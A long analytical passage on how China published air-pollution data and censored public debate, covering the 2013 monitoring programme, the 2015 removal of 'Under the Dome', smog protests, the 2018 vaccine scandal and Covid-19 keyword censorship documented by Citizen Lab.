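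Internet users reacted two days before the press did. But reporters could quote alarming official figures because the State Council had ordered the measurements a year earlier. Most newspapers covering SARS had to wait for the leadership to release the numbers. In 2013 the monitors updated the figures every hour, and editors who printed them were repeating government data. Anyone could also see the pollution for themselves.

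### The action plan and the "war"

The leadership initiated the next two steps, after more than a year of public complaint. In September 2013 the State Council issued its Action Plan on Air Pollution, which required the region around Beijing to cut PM2.5 by 25 percent from its 2012 level by 2017, the Yangtze River Delta by 20 percent and the Pearl River Delta by 15 percent. Beijing itself had to lower its annual average to about 60 micrograms per cubic meter. The plan made provincial governments answerable for the results and required the central government to name the ten cities with the best air and the ten with the worst every month. The central government therefore had a reason to keep publishing the readings, which local officials now had reason to fear.

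On 5 March 2014 Li, by then premier, told the National People's Congress that China would declare war on pollution with the same determination as its war on poverty. He called smog nature's red-light warning against "inefficient and blind development". Few newspapers would have dared to criticise the country's growth model in those terms themselves, but now they could quote the premier. The film "Under the Dome" appeared less than a year later.

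### What publishing the readings changed

Before the automatic monitors, local officials collected and reported the pollution data on which their superiors judged them. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) measured the resulting distortion in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* using a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump at a known date. Installing a monitor doesn't make the air dirtier, so a jump in reported pollution on that day suggests that the earlier reports were too low. Across 654 comparisons, reported PM10 rose by 35 percent immediately after automation and stayed higher.

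New equipment could produce a jump even if nobody had cheated. But the working-paper version by Greenstone and colleagues found larger under-reporting in poorer cities and in cities whose air had actually been dirtier. Deliberate falsification explains that pattern more easily, because officials in dirty cities had more to hide. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) presents the finding as an example of how technology lets a central government check the subordinates it depends on for information. Monitors gave Beijing some of this information without the press criticism that the ruler in Lorentzen's model tolerates to get it.

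Online searches for masks and air filters also rose after automation. Greenstone and colleagues infer that the earlier, falsely reassuring figures had led people to protect themselves too little.

The government introduced the monitoring programme in stages, so *From Fog to Smog* (Barwick, Li and colleagues, 2024) could compare cities that already had real-time readings with cities that did not yet have them. After the programme reached a city, residents did more to avoid outdoor pollution and spent more on protective products, which reduced deaths from pollution. An earlier version estimated the reduction at nearly 7 percent of pollution's mortality cost, worth about 130 billion yuan a year. The published version puts the health benefits at about ten times the costs, an estimate the researchers call conservative.

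Some people in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou were already following US readings on their phones before the programme. Most of the 367 cities the network eventually covered had no foreign consulate with a monitor, so the official readings probably mattered most there. The two studies don't measure whether the figures made people more critical of the government.

### The figures up to 2026

The measured improvement since 2013 is large.

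| | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, average PM2.5 (micrograms per cubic metre) | 89.5 | 27 |
| Beijing, days of heavy pollution | 58 | 1 |
| Beijing, days of good air | 176 | 311 |
| China, average PM2.5 | about 68 | 28 |

The concentrations come from a vice-minister's press conference, reported in Beijing News' *Beijing's 2025 PM2.5 Concentration Down 70% on 2013* (2026), and the day counts come from Xinhua's *Beijing sees best air quality, heavy pollution nearly eliminated* (2026). The ministry said the national average fell 59 percent, and the 2013 baseline of 68 is calculated from that. This baseline is less certain than Beijing's, because most cities did not yet publish PM2.5 in 2013. Beijing's average is now below the 2012 limit of 35 but more than five times the World Health Organization's current guideline of 5.

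Officials could have exaggerated the fall, given their record before automation. The vice-minister also cited a study in *Nature Cities* that used satellite observations, which local officials cannot alter. It found that 1,974 cities worldwide became richer per person between 2019 and 2024 while their levels of nitrogen dioxide, another pollutant from burning fuel, declined. Of these cities, 719 were in China. Because the study covers a different pollutant and only the later years, it supports the direction of the official trend but not its size.

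The government still publishes unfavourable readings. From January to September 2026 the national average was 24.9 micrograms, down 3.9 percent from a year earlier, but in the region around Beijing it rose 12.1 percent to 37.0, according to Xinhua's *National Average PM2.5 Fell 3.9% in First Three Quarters* (2026). The national figure can't be compared with the annual one because it leaves out the start of the winter heating season. In one case, guidance of public opinion affected the choice of headline but not the data. In July the regional average rose 0.5 percent while Beijing's fell by the same percentage, and the headline of Beijing News' *Beijing's July PM2.5 Down 0.5% Year on Year* (2026) gave only the fall.

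### Why the readings were hard to withdraw

Air quality readings are harder to censor than a film or an article, which censors can remove once and wait for people to forget. The monitoring network produces new readings every hour in hundreds of cities, so if the government stopped publishing them, people would notice the same day, probably during bad smog. There is also no author to punish. The central government would also lose a check on local officials, and the targets in the action plan would mean little if nobody could see whether a province had met them. For years, Beijing residents could have turned back to the embassy's figures.

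That last safeguard weakened in March 2025, when the US State Department stopped sharing air readings from its embassies around the world, citing its budget.

Officials can withdraw other numbers more easily. In August 2023 the National Bureau of Statistics stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate after it reached a record 21.3 percent. It resumed publication in January 2024 with a new method and a lower figure. The bureau produced the rate monthly from its own survey, and nobody outside could replace it.

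Controls on pollution data also continued after 2012. In February 2013, a month after the frank coverage of the smog, the environment ministry refused a lawyer's request for the results of a national soil survey, calling them a state secret. The ministry published a summary in April 2014. During the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Beijing that November, a popular air-quality app replaced the embassy's readings with the city's and told users it was following instructions from above. The app did not name the authority that gave the instructions, so the episode is not enough to establish when the window closed.

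Public comment also had limits, especially where it could lead to a protest. In May 2013 residents of Kunming, in the south-west, demonstrated against a planned petrochemical plant. Officials in nearby Anning ordered shops to record the names of people who bought white T-shirts, on which protesters could print slogans. Dirty air was an acceptable topic at the time, and *People's Daily* discussed it, but the authorities treated a crowd objecting to a particular plant as a security problem.

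Local officials also found ways around the automatic monitors. In Xi'an, environment bureau staff stuffed gauze into the air intakes to lower the readings, and a court convicted them in 2017. The paper discussed in *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* describes a newer method, in which a monitoring reform led to collusion through procurement contracts and then to under-reporting. Since the readings are the main evidence that the "war" succeeded, such cases are more awkward for the leadership than they would have been in the Blue Sky years.

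By November 2026 Chinese media could treat the smog as history. ifeng's *In 2025 Beijing Had Only One Heavy-Pollution Day Left* (2026), a short article on the broadcaster Phoenix's website, describes families buying air purifiers and people photographing the rare blue sky of the 2014 summit, then gives the figures for 2025. It mentions neither the embassy's monitor nor the users who had asked for the data.

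## "Under the Dome", 2015, and the controls that followed

On 28 February 2015, almost a year after Premier Li Keqiang declared war on pollution, Chai Jing released *Under the Dome*, a 104-minute online documentary about smog. Chai had been one of the best-known reporters at China Central Television until she resigned in 2014, and she paid for the film with about one million yuan of her own money. The *People's Daily* website hosted it and the new environment minister praised it, but about a week later it was gone from China's main video sites.

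### What the film argued

Most of the film is a lecture in which Chai uses charts, animations and filmed interviews to explain to a studio audience what smog is, where it comes from and how China could get rid of it. She begins with a chart of Beijing's air in January 2013, when the city had 25 days of severe smog. She became pregnant early that year, and surgeons removed a benign tumour from her daughter soon after the birth. Chai feared that pollution had caused the tumour. Fang Zhouzi, the science writer from the dispute over GM food, claimed that she had invented the story.

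According to IEEE Spectrum's *Censors Take On China's Silent Spring Moment*, Chai attributes 60 percent of the smog to burning coal and oil. She blames heavy industries such as steel, which produce more than China needs, and the state oil companies, including Sinopec and China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC). The oil companies set the standards for the petrol and diesel they sell, and they would have to pay to make that fuel cleaner.

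Her other main target is weak enforcement. At a steel plant in Hebei, she and inspectors from the environment ministry watch smoke billow around the equipment that should be filtering it. Xiong Yuehui, a department head at the ministry, tells her that such plants are untouchable because they provide 100,000 jobs in the province. At a filling station, the owner refuses to give inspectors a diesel sample and tells them they have "the obligation, but not the authority" to inspect. Chai shows that the law is so vague that he may be right.

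Chai looks for solutions in London and Los Angeles, which cleaned up their air. She wants more competition in the oil industry and a regulator with real powers. She also asks viewers to call the ministry's hotline and photograph polluters.

Chai does not ask who gave the oil companies their power, and Edwards (2015), in *300 million clicks*, points out that she never mentions the one-party state behind them. Michigan Public noted at the time that she also does not call for China's leaders to answer for their policies. Edwards doubts her claim that she hardly noticed the smog of January 2013, because she had reported on the environment since 2004. He reads the claim as a way to side with viewers whom state media had told for years that smog was only fog. The film therefore criticizes the government's performance without challenging Party rule, which keeps it on the safer side of Shao's boundary.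 Hao Wu, a Chinese filmmaker quoted in New America's *China Hails, Then Bans a Documentary* (2015), still found it "confrontational" because Chai blamed the government for not enforcing its own rules.

### From release to removal

The film appeared on a Saturday, first on the *People's Daily* site, with an interview, and then on the video sites Youku, Tudou and Tencent, according to ChinaFile's *Why Has This Environmental Documentary Gone Viral on China's Internet?* (2015). The first known instruction to limit discussion of the film is dated the same day, though that may be the date it leaked rather than the date it was issued. In the text published by China Digital Times, an authority tells all media to stop promoting the film and orders controls on online opinion about it. The site withheld the name of the issuing office to protect its source.

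On Sunday 1 March, his second day as environment minister, Chen Jining praised the film to Chinese reporters and compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides. If the leaked order's date is right, he did this a day after other officials had told the media to stop promoting the film. By Tuesday the film's title was the most-searched term on Baidu, according to a Foreign Policy article summarised by Bishop (2015) in *The Sinocism China Newsletter*.

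The National People's Congress opened on 5 March. Li Keqiang called pollution a "blight" and promised to fight it. Dialogue Earth reported that the propaganda department had told the media to stop covering the film during the congress and had asked for tighter management of Weibo, WeChat and phone apps. Mainstream media also covered air pollution in general less than they had during the previous year's session.

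On Friday afternoon the main video sites deleted the film on orders from the Central Propaganda Department, according to a New York Times report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2015). Gan found it gone from Youku, Sohu, LeTv and the *People's Daily* portal (*'Under the Dome' pollution documentary blocked on Chinese websites*). China Digital Times published an order, dated the same day, requiring video sites to delete the film and control comments on it, and threatening journalists with severe punishment if they posted forbidden content on their own accounts. Also on Friday, Xi Jinping told delegates to the congress that the government would punish polluters "with an iron hand".

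Some accounts date the removal to Saturday 7 March, when the news agency AFP checked Youku and iQiyi. The sites removed the film at most a day apart. There is no visible sign here of the disobedience that Miller found at Weibo, probably because the order was explicit and came from the central authorities.

Comments about the film stayed online after the film was removed. On Saturday people were still complaining on Weibo about the removal, according to AFP's *Smog documentary blocked by China after becoming viral hit* (2015). On Sunday a media technology magazine opened a Weibo topic page that asked whether the film had been banned. China Digital Times' *Sensitive Words* (2015) found by testing that by Monday 9 March, Weibo had blocked searches for the film's title, but a search for Chai's name still worked and led to the magazine's post. The site also reports that an unnamed Shanghai journalist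 was suspended after leaking a directive on Weibo.

Weibo had also blocked searches that combined "smog" with "APEC". Beijing's air had been unusually clean during the APEC summit of November 2014, and people called the clear sky "APEC blue". When the sky cleared again for the congress, some called it "Chai Jing blue". The joke implied that officials could clean the air when they wanted to, which is probably why censors blocked the combination.

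### How many people watched

Reported view counts for the film range from more than 100 million to more than 300 million. AFP reported more than 155 million views in the first day, while Bates College's *China’s social-media censors quicker than previously thought, Auer’s research reveals* (2015) reported more than 100 million in two days. ChinaFile reported more than 200 million by 6 March, and Dialogue Earth more than 300 million in the first week. The figures differ partly because they cover different sites and days. The Bates article also reports that people mentioned the film nearly 300 million times on Weibo, so someone may have mistaken mentions for views.

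All these figures count clicks. As Edwards notes, one person can click several times, and nobody knows how many people watched all 104 minutes. He concludes that tens of millions of people, and perhaps hundreds of millions, watched at least part of the film. Even the lower estimate far exceeds the circulation of the newspapers that reported on SARS.

### Which comments censors deleted

Censors began deleting posts well before they deleted the film. Matthew Auer, of Bates College, and King-wa Fu, of the University of Hong Kong, found that censors had acted against hundreds of users on 1 and 2 March, according to *Social-media messages in China censored, new research reveals* (2015). They used Weiboscope, a project that follows about 350,000 popular Weibo accounts and records which posts disappear.

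The deleted posts included text that condemned the state and photographs of people protesting against pollution, some of whom held placards asking the government to reduce the haze. Auer also found many deleted posts that were only sarcastic or mildly critical, though censors often leave such posts alone.

The deleted photographs fit the theory of collective-action potential, since Auer and Fu concluded that censors objected to the act of demonstrating rather than to the messages on the placards. The deleted text is harder for the theory to explain, because censors seem to have singled out criticism of the state. This evidence is weaker than the 2011 study's because the published accounts give no deletion rates, so they don't show whether supportive posts survived more often.

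The same problem affects a list of words found in the deleted posts. According to Pollution Solutions' *Why is China Censoring this Pollution Documentary?* (2015), each post contained at least one of "Chai Jing", "smog", "blue sky", "dome", "air" and "CNPC". Almost any post about the film would contain one of the first five. Only "CNPC" is informative, and it is consistent with Fu's statement that the energy sector was especially sensitive. Fu also said that deletion began when users connected the smog to the government.

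The Bates article places these deletions before any censorship directive, but the order dated 28 February contradicts that. If China Digital Times has the date right, Weibo's staff were carrying out an instruction to control opinion. If not, they were acting on their own judgement or on an order that has not leaked.

### Why the film disappeared

By 7 March the government had given no reason for the removal (The Washington Times, 2015), and by June it still had not. China Digital Times suggested the annual session, the accusations against the oil companies and the film's popularity as possible reasons. Other observers have suggested fear of protest and disagreement within the government.

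The session probably sped up the film's removal. Officials are more cautious when thousands of delegates are in Beijing, and the propaganda department tied its ban on coverage to the meeting. But the congress closed in mid-March and the film did not return. Cui Yongyuan had also released his GM film just before the 2014 annual meetings, and it stayed online.

The oil companies had reason to want the film removed. Wan Zhanxiang published an article dismissing Chai's proposals as old European and American methods. Dialogue Earth identifies Wan as a manager in Sinopec's quality and standards department, while IEEE Spectrum identifies Wan as a CNPC official. Some people suspected polluting industries of organising the attacks on Chai. But there is no evidence that a company asked for the deletion, and the Party was investigating CNPC for corruption at the time. Wan also wrote that controlling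 smog was the government's responsibility, a claim similar to those censors were deleting from Weibo.

An explanation of the removal based on the film's content also has to account for the first six days. Staff at the *People's Daily* site could see on Saturday whom Chai accused, and they still hosted the film. By Friday the film had not changed, but its audience was enormous, many viewers were blaming the state and the congress had opened. A large audience alone did not always lead to removal. *Dying to Survive*, a 2018 feature film about patients who could not afford cancer drugs, was a great success and stayed in cinemas.

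Chai had also asked viewers to act, and some did. Calls to the ministry's hotline reportedly rose by 240 percent. An app she mentioned, which shows the ministry's data and lets users report factories, reached three million users. Activists in face masks protested in Xi'an with signs about the government's duty to control smog, according to Prospect Journal's *Looking “Under the Dome”* (2015). On the Friday the film was removed, people circulated messages online calling for rallies that weekend, although Gan could not verify all of them.

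The protest in Xi'an meets the 2013 definition of collective-action potential, and so would the rallies, if they took place. The film shows no protest and asks for phone calls and photographs, not gatherings, so it meets the definition only because of what some viewers did. Auer mentions European press reports that people in the censored photographs were among those arrested. The hotline and the app kept operating, perhaps because they sent complaints to officials one at a time.

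Disagreement within the government best explains why the film received official help. The environment ministry was weak, and the film argued that the ministry needed more power. Its officials had given Chai interviews, and the new minister had good reason to welcome the film. Sun describes this kind of alliance between government bodies and journalists. Edwards thinks a factional conflict is more likely than a planned campaign to build support for policies already decided, because cleaner air was popular anyway and the film raised questions about China's whole model of development. The weakness of his explanation is that almost any reversal can look like a factional conflict.

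The ministry's interests and the propaganda authorities' caution are probably enough to explain both decisions, without any struggle among the top leaders. The ministry and the *People's Daily* site promoted the film. The propaganda authorities tried to contain the discussion from the first weekend, and deleted the film when that failed during the most closely watched political meeting of the year. This account depends heavily on the date of the first leaked order. If the order came several days later, the authorities may have been content with the film until they saw the reaction.

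Freedom House analysed 75 leaked directives from 2015, and five of them dealt with "Under the Dome", according to its *China Media Bulletin* (2016).

### Smog protests and smog alerts, 2016 and 2017

People still argued publicly about smog after the removal, but local authorities reacted harshly when they protested in the street. The best-documented case is Chengdu, the capital of Sichuan province, where heavy smog covered the city for days in early December 2016 and many residents blamed petrochemical plants. People posted photographs and angry messages on Weibo and WeChat, and some called for a protest on Saturday 10 December in Tianfu Square, in the city centre.

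Police blocked the roads to the square that day, and Weibo quickly deleted the calls, Tang reported in the South China Morning Post. A group of artists then held a silent sit-in, wearing masks. Police took them away and released them hours later. Sixth Tone reported that some artists had applied unsuccessfully for a protest permit, and that 40 to 50 relatives and friends waited at the police station until almost two in the morning. An article about the sit-in had about 300,000 views before it was deleted on Monday.

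Officials also took control of reporting. They invited three Sichuan outlets to write about the petrochemical industry if the city's environmental protection bureau could check the drafts, and told all other outlets to wait, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Chengdu authorities clamp down on air pollution reporting following protests* (2016). Another order banned independent reporting, photographs and video, according to Radio Free Asia's *China Cracks Down on Chengdu Smog Protests, Detains Activists, Muzzles Media*. Global Voices' *Chinese authorities are burying their heads not in sand but in smog* (2016) said that censors had deleted all discussion of the city's smog on WeChat, a claim that is hard to verify and probably exaggerated. It also relayed a report that hospital doctors were under orders not to link smog to illness.

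Residents could also cite the US consulate in Chengdu, whose own air readings ranged from "Unhealthy" to "Very Unhealthy" that week, but these figures gave the protesters little protection. *Engaging truthiness and obfuscation in a political ecology*, a study of the Chengdu protest, describes how the label "anti-science" was used to discredit the protesters, and warns scholars not to overrate what alternative data can do against authoritarian control of the environment. People were objecting to particular plants, and the local government, unlike the environment ministry in 2011, had no reason of its own to agree with them.

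In mid-January 2017 the central government also reportedly stopped local weather bureaus from issuing smog alerts and gave the task to one central department. This could make alerts more consistent, but local forecasters could no longer warn people first. The next month police in Chengdu detained a man surnamed Lan for posting a warning about air pollution, Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reported. Shu Xiangxin, a lawyer in Shandong, objected that constructive criticism was not the same as spreading rumours. Police also detained someone who had used false pollution claims to advertise property and warned two people who had used them to sell air purifiers.

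As with SARS and food safety, people who issued their own warnings risked punishment. All of these measures except the change to alerts were local, so they are better evidence of the limits on discussion than of how long the topic stayed open nationally.

### What happened to Chai Jing

Chai stayed silent after the removal. In June 2015 the Society of Entrepreneurs and Ecology, a Chinese group of environmentally minded business people, gave the film an award, and she sent a friend to collect it. Dialogue Earth's *China's widely-watched pollution documentary scoops major award* (2015) reports that by then the interview was gone from the *People's Daily* site, and some officials who had spoken to her were saying they did not support the film. Speculation that she held US citizenship led nationalists to accuse her of taking foreign money. In March, some of the people she had thanked in the credits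 told Dialogue Earth that they were under pressure.

Chai was not prosecuted, unlike Zhao Lianhai, who had organised the parents of sick children, but her career in China was over. She moved to Barcelona in 2017, and the terrorist attack there that August drew her back to journalism. On 17 August 2023 she released a series of interviews with former jihadists on YouTube. Chinese video sites blocked it within an hour, according to Storybench's *Breaking a New Dawn*, although its subject was Islamist violence in Europe. By then censors were apparently reacting to who she was, as Gallagher and Miller's work on prominent users would predict.

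Chai Jing's later programmes covered more politically sensitive subjects than the film. She interviewed survivors of the Cultural Revolution, writers whose lives the 1989 crackdown had changed, and a Chinese man fighting for Russia in Ukraine. By April 2025 her YouTube channel had more than 850,000 subscribers, even though YouTube is accessible in China only through a VPN and Chinese platforms were deleting videos that repackaged her programmes, according to Michigan Public's *Chai Jing* (2025). Her memoir of her years in state television stayed on sale in China until 2025, when shops withdrew it after she interviewed a veteran of the Chinese civil war about Taiwan. She now works alone, partly because she worries about the safety of anyone who helps her.

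The film does not appear to have returned to any major Chinese video site. The version with English subtitles is still on YouTube.

### What people could still report

Official data supported much of the environmental reporting that survived. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, says users of the pollution app reported more than 300 factories, which then had to change their behaviour. Its figures come from the period of enthusiasm after the film, so they don't show how long the effect lasted.

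State media also went on discussing the causes of smog. *Exploring Environmental Health on Weibo* compared posts by *People's Daily* (the Party's own newspaper), *China Daily* and the Chinese edition of the Wall Street Journal. All three carried criticism of policies that sacrificed the environment to growth, and said that everyone shared responsibility for the environment. *People's Daily* was the least critical of the government and the Wall Street Journal the most. Only the Wall Street Journal questioned whether official information was reliable.

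| Clock | Started | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Item: *Under the Dome* | 28 February 2015 | 6 or 7 March 2015, after six or seven days |
| Window | 29 February 2012, when the State Council approved the PM2.5 standard | 28 February to 6 March 2015, after about three years |
| Topic | 29 February 2012 | Still running in November 2026, more than 14 years later |

The date the window closed is less certain than the date the film was deleted. The order of 28 February may have come from a local office, while the New York Times attributes the deletion on 6 March to the Central Propaganda Department. Both orders were about one film and the comments on it. If only restrictions on discussing smog as a whole count, the window could extend to January 2017, when the central government took over smog alerts, making it almost five years long.

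## Public health from 2018 to Covid-19

In July 2018, three years after the authorities removed *Under the Dome*, two works about medicine reached huge audiences in China. *Dying to Survive*, a feature film about cancer patients, opened on 5 July, won the premier's support and stayed in cinemas. "King of Vaccines", an essay about a company that had made defective vaccines for children, appeared on WeChat on 21 July and disappeared the next day. Eighteen months later, Covid-19 broke out in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province. The leadership opened a public debate about the outbreak but narrowed it within weeks, and in 2022 it fought doubt about its own Covid policy.

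### "Dying to Survive" and "King of Vaccines"

The film's hero, Cheng Yong, is a Shanghai trader who smuggles a cheap Indian copy of a Swiss leukaemia drug. He is loosely based on Lu Yong, a leukaemia patient who imported such drugs for himself and others and whose case was dropped in 2015, according to Sixth Tone's *The Black Comedy About Cancer That Could Change China*. Within about two weeks, the film had taken more than $335 million and prompted calls for government action, according to CNN's *Box office hit sparks debate on drug prices in China* (2018).

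Cao (2018) reports in *Premier urges cheaper prices of anti-cancer drugs* that Premier Li Keqiang responded to the film *Dying to Survive* with a written instruction to cut the price of cancer drugs faster. The instruction continued existing policy. China had abolished import tariffs on cancer drugs in May, and cabinet meetings in April and June had already promised lower prices. According to Gan and Yan, in *Why China’s premier used hit movie ‘Dying to Survive’*, Li's campaign was moving slowly, and he found the film useful because millions of people were suddenly demanding what he had already asked officials to do.

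Officials had also influenced the story. Batson (2018) points out in *Lessons from watching Dying to Survive* that the film ends with a timeline of the government measures that solved the problem. Its police are upright, its judges are wise and its villain is a foreign drug company. Its hero goes to prison, although Lu Yong never served a sentence. Lu wrote that the producers had told him a political leader wanted the film to play up the government's role and play down individual heroics.

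*What the Success of “Dying to Survive” Means for Chinese Movies* (Cinema Escapist, 2018) notes that the film's patients organise through online chat groups and that a pastor distributes the smuggled drugs through his church. These scenes should have worried censors if they mainly feared collective action. But the scenes are set in the past and concern a problem that the film presents as solved, so viewers had no protest to join.

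The vaccine scandal was still unfolding when the essay came out. In mid-July regulators had ordered Changsheng Bio-technology, a large vaccine maker in the north-eastern province of Jilin, to stop production because it had fabricated records for its rabies vaccine. The company had also made a substandard vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, which 215,184 children had received, according to The Lancet's *Vaccine scandal and confidence crisis in China* (2018). The news attracted little attention for six days, until former journalists who ran the WeChat account Shou Lou Chu published "King of Vaccines", which combined public information about the company with an account of its chairwoman's business dealings.

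China Media Project's *This Week in China's Media* puts the essay's readership at more than five million. Jourdan and Li, writing for Reuters, say only tens of thousands read it before it was deleted, but copies spread widely, and some users stored the text on a blockchain so that nobody could remove it. Mentions of the company on WeChat rose 25-fold in a day.

The essay disappeared on 22 July, probably before Li Keqiang's statement that the scandal had crossed a "moral red line" appeared on the government's website at 11 that night. Xi Jinping called the scandal "vile and shocking" on 23 July, during a visit to Rwanda. The original post stayed down even after Xi had condemned the company, and China Media Project found only a notice that the post had violated regulations.

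Censorship of vaccine posts peaked on 22 July at 63 of every 10,000 posts, compared with 53 in a similar scandal in 2016, according to Fu King-wa, whose Weiboscope project also tracked the deletions over *Under the Dome*. The rate was still low, at less than 1 percent, and Fu said censors basically let people mention the scandal. Some users thought the censors had relaxed once the leaders had spoken. Fu gave his figures to the South China Morning Post for *China censors social media posts about vaccine scandal, monitor says*, which also quoted a deleted post demanding that drug regulators resign. The period of relative openness lasted two or three days. A reporter at a Shenzhen media group told the newspaper that the authorities had banned coverage from Tuesday 24 July. On 25 July a leaked directive told websites to use only official copy on their front pages and not to link to earlier scandals,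 according to China Digital Times' *Minireview* (2019).

People could safely condemn Changsheng throughout. Police soon had the chairwoman and 14 others in custody, and in October regulators fined the company 9.1 billion yuan. Families who pressed their own claims had much less protection. Human Rights Watch (2018) describes a family in Henan whose daughter fell ill after vaccinations in 2015. The authorities detained her father for four months, and her grandmother received a two-year sentence for "provoking trouble", the charge also used against Zhao Lianhai in the milk scandal. The China Project's *And then they came for my mom's WeChat group* describes videos of parents demonstrating outside the National Health Commission in Beijing on 30 July 2018, demanding punishment for officials as well as for Changsheng.

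The film and the essay differed in several ways, and two cases cannot show which difference decided the outcome. Censors had approved the film in advance, while nobody had checked the essay. The film blamed a foreign company, while the essay criticized a Chinese firm that Chinese inspectors were supposed to supervise. Timing was probably at least as important. The film came out after the State Council had begun to act, so it could end with the results. The essay appeared before any top leader had responded and made the government look slow. This distinction also fits *Under the Dome*, whose audience was asking for measures that the government had not yet delivered.

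### The first three weeks of Covid-19

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist in Wuhan, privately warned fellow doctors about patients with an illness like SARS. Ai Fen, a director at Wuhan Central Hospital, posted information about it on WeChat the same day, and her superiors reprimanded her. On 3 January police made Li sign a statement that his messages were false and had disturbed public order. He was one of eight people whom the Wuhan authorities punished for "spreading rumours".

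Online censorship began at once and had little to do with gatherings. On 31 December, the day Wuhan's health commission issued its first public notice on the disease, the live-streaming service YY added 45 terms to its blacklist, including "Unknown Wuhan pneumonia" and "Wuhan seafood market". *Censored Contagion* (2020), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, dates the change exactly because YY stores the list inside its app and the group had been downloading each version since 2015. Also on 31 December, according to Global Voices, Weibo deleted a post within an hour even though it reassured readers, saying that the pneumonia could not be judged to be SARS and praising Wuhan's virus laboratory.

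Central authorities joined in during the first week of January. The CAC ordered news sites to use only government material on the outbreak and not to compare it with SARS. Meanwhile, Chinese officials were briefing foreign governments. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman later said China had notified the United States 30 times since 3 January. The direct reporting system the government had built after SARS did not warn the public earlier, because officials still decided what to announce.

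### From 20 January to 3 February 2020

On 20 January Xinhua published an instruction by Xi to contain the outbreak and release information promptly. That evening Zhong Nanshan, the respiratory specialist who led the government's expert group, confirmed on state television that the virus passed between people. Three days later the government locked down Wuhan.

For the next two weeks Chinese journalists reported with a freedom that many had not had for years. Reporters from the magazines *Caixin*, *Caijing* and *Sanlian Life Weekly* went to Wuhan, where they described hospitals turning away patients and questioned the official chronology. On 27 January Wuhan's mayor told state television that a local government needed authorisation before it could disclose an epidemic, which came close to blaming his superiors. The next day an article on a Supreme People's Court social media account defended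 the eight "rumour" spreaders, arguing that people might have been better protected if they had believed the rumour and worn masks. Li Wenliang, by then a patient himself, told *Caixin* that a healthy society should have more than one voice.

Ordinary users had less freedom to speak, as during SARS. Police announcements collected by Citizen Lab listed 254 people penalised for "spreading rumours" between 22 and 28 January, the same week a court account called one such rumour useful.

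On 3 February Xi told the Politburo Standing Committee to strengthen guidance of public opinion and tighten the management of online media. Two days later the CAC announced special inspections of Sina Weibo, Tencent and ByteDance and threatened accounts "spreading fear". *Qiushi* printed Xi's speech in mid-February, revealing that he had given orders about the virus on 7 January, almost two weeks before the public heard of any. Xi probably wanted to show that he had acted early, but the date also made it harder to blame only Wuhan for the silence.

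The first known central restriction after the opening came at the meeting of 3 February, so the Covid-19 window lasted 14 days, compared with about two months for SARS. One reason may be that in 2020 the leadership had an agency for controlling the internet, with offices in every province, which it did not have in 2003.

### The death of Li Wenliang

Li Wenliang died of Covid-19 early on 7 February. People mourned him online, and many were angry at the police who had silenced him. The hashtag "WeWantFreeSpeech" drew over two million views on Weibo in five hours before censors removed it, according to Freedom House.

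The censors' instructions for that night are unusually well documented. In December 2020 ProPublica, a US non-profit newsroom, and the New York Times published an analysis of more than 3,200 directives and 1,800 memos and other files from the CAC's offices in Hangzhou, a city in eastern China. One directive called Li's death an "unprecedented challenge". The CAC told news sites not to send push notifications about it and told platforms to take his name off their lists of trending topics gradually, which would be less noticeable than a sudden disappearance.

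Censors had to allow grief, but they tried to stop it from turning into something else. They watched for pictures of candles and people in masks, and for all-black images. One directive listed a video interview with Li's tearful mother as an example of "taking advantage of this incident". Officials ordered paid commenters to hide their identity, avoid crude patriotism and be "sleek and silent". These orders support Roberts's account of friction and flooding better than deletion figures could, because they record what officials were trying to achieve.

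The authorities then took control of how Li was remembered. Central investigators went to Wuhan, the police withdrew his reprimand in March, and Hubei province declared him a martyr in April. Even so, on 5 April Citizen Lab found WeChat blocking messages that contained his name together with "Xinhua", "martyrs" and "CCP", so users could not necessarily discuss who was praising him.

### Keyword tests and leaked orders

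WeChat keeps its blacklist on its own servers, so Citizen Lab had to find the blocked terms by testing. The researchers set up a group chat with two accounts registered in Canada and one in mainland China. One Canadian account sent the text of news articles, and whenever the Chinese account failed to receive an article, they cut the text down to the shortest set of words that triggered the block. WeChat usually blocked a message only if it contained every word in a set.

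Between 1 January and 15 February 2020 they found 516 blocked combinations about the virus.

| Subject of the combination | Number | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Central leaders | 192 | 87 percent referred to Xi, many of them neutrally |
| Government bodies and policies | 138 | 39 percent were critical; 51 combinations neutrally described known policies |
| Hong Kong, Taiwan and Macau | 99 | Most concerned Hong Kong, including a strike by medical workers |

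The remaining combinations included health information and references to Li Wenliang. One blocked combination contained "public opinion guidance", "Politburo", "centralized leadership" and "standing committee", so a message quoting the official account of a meeting could have been blocked. Another paired "coronavirus" with the US Centers for Disease Control.

The number of blocked combinations found rose from 132 in January to 384 in the first half of February. The leaked directives suggest that censorship tightened sharply after Xi's speech, but the increase may partly reflect how the tests worked. They depended on what newspapers were writing, and February's papers contained far more about the virus. Many of the sample articles also came from Hong Kong and Taiwan, which makes political combinations more likely to turn up. The tests also don't show what share of ordinary messages WeChat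 blocked, or whether the company acted on orders.

Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion II* (2020) reports that the researchers continued testing and had collected 2,174 censored keywords by mid-May. As the epidemic spread abroad, the blocked terms came to include references to quarrels with the United States and Europe, and even remarks by China's own ambassador to France after his embassy caused a scandal there. Some blocks lasted a few days and others months, Citizen Lab researcher Lotus Ruan told the South China Morning Post (*How WeChat censored even neutral messages about the coronavirus in China*). Messages containing the pair with the US disease agency later went through.

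These results count heavily against a simple version of the collective-action theory, because almost none of the published terms, apart from those on the Hong Kong strike, concerned a gathering. But the King team studied public posts, while Citizen Lab studied private group chats, where software filtered messages before delivery. Software that blocks every message containing Xi's name and "epidemic spread" can't distinguish praise from criticism, and the company may have preferred to block too many messages rather than miss an insult.

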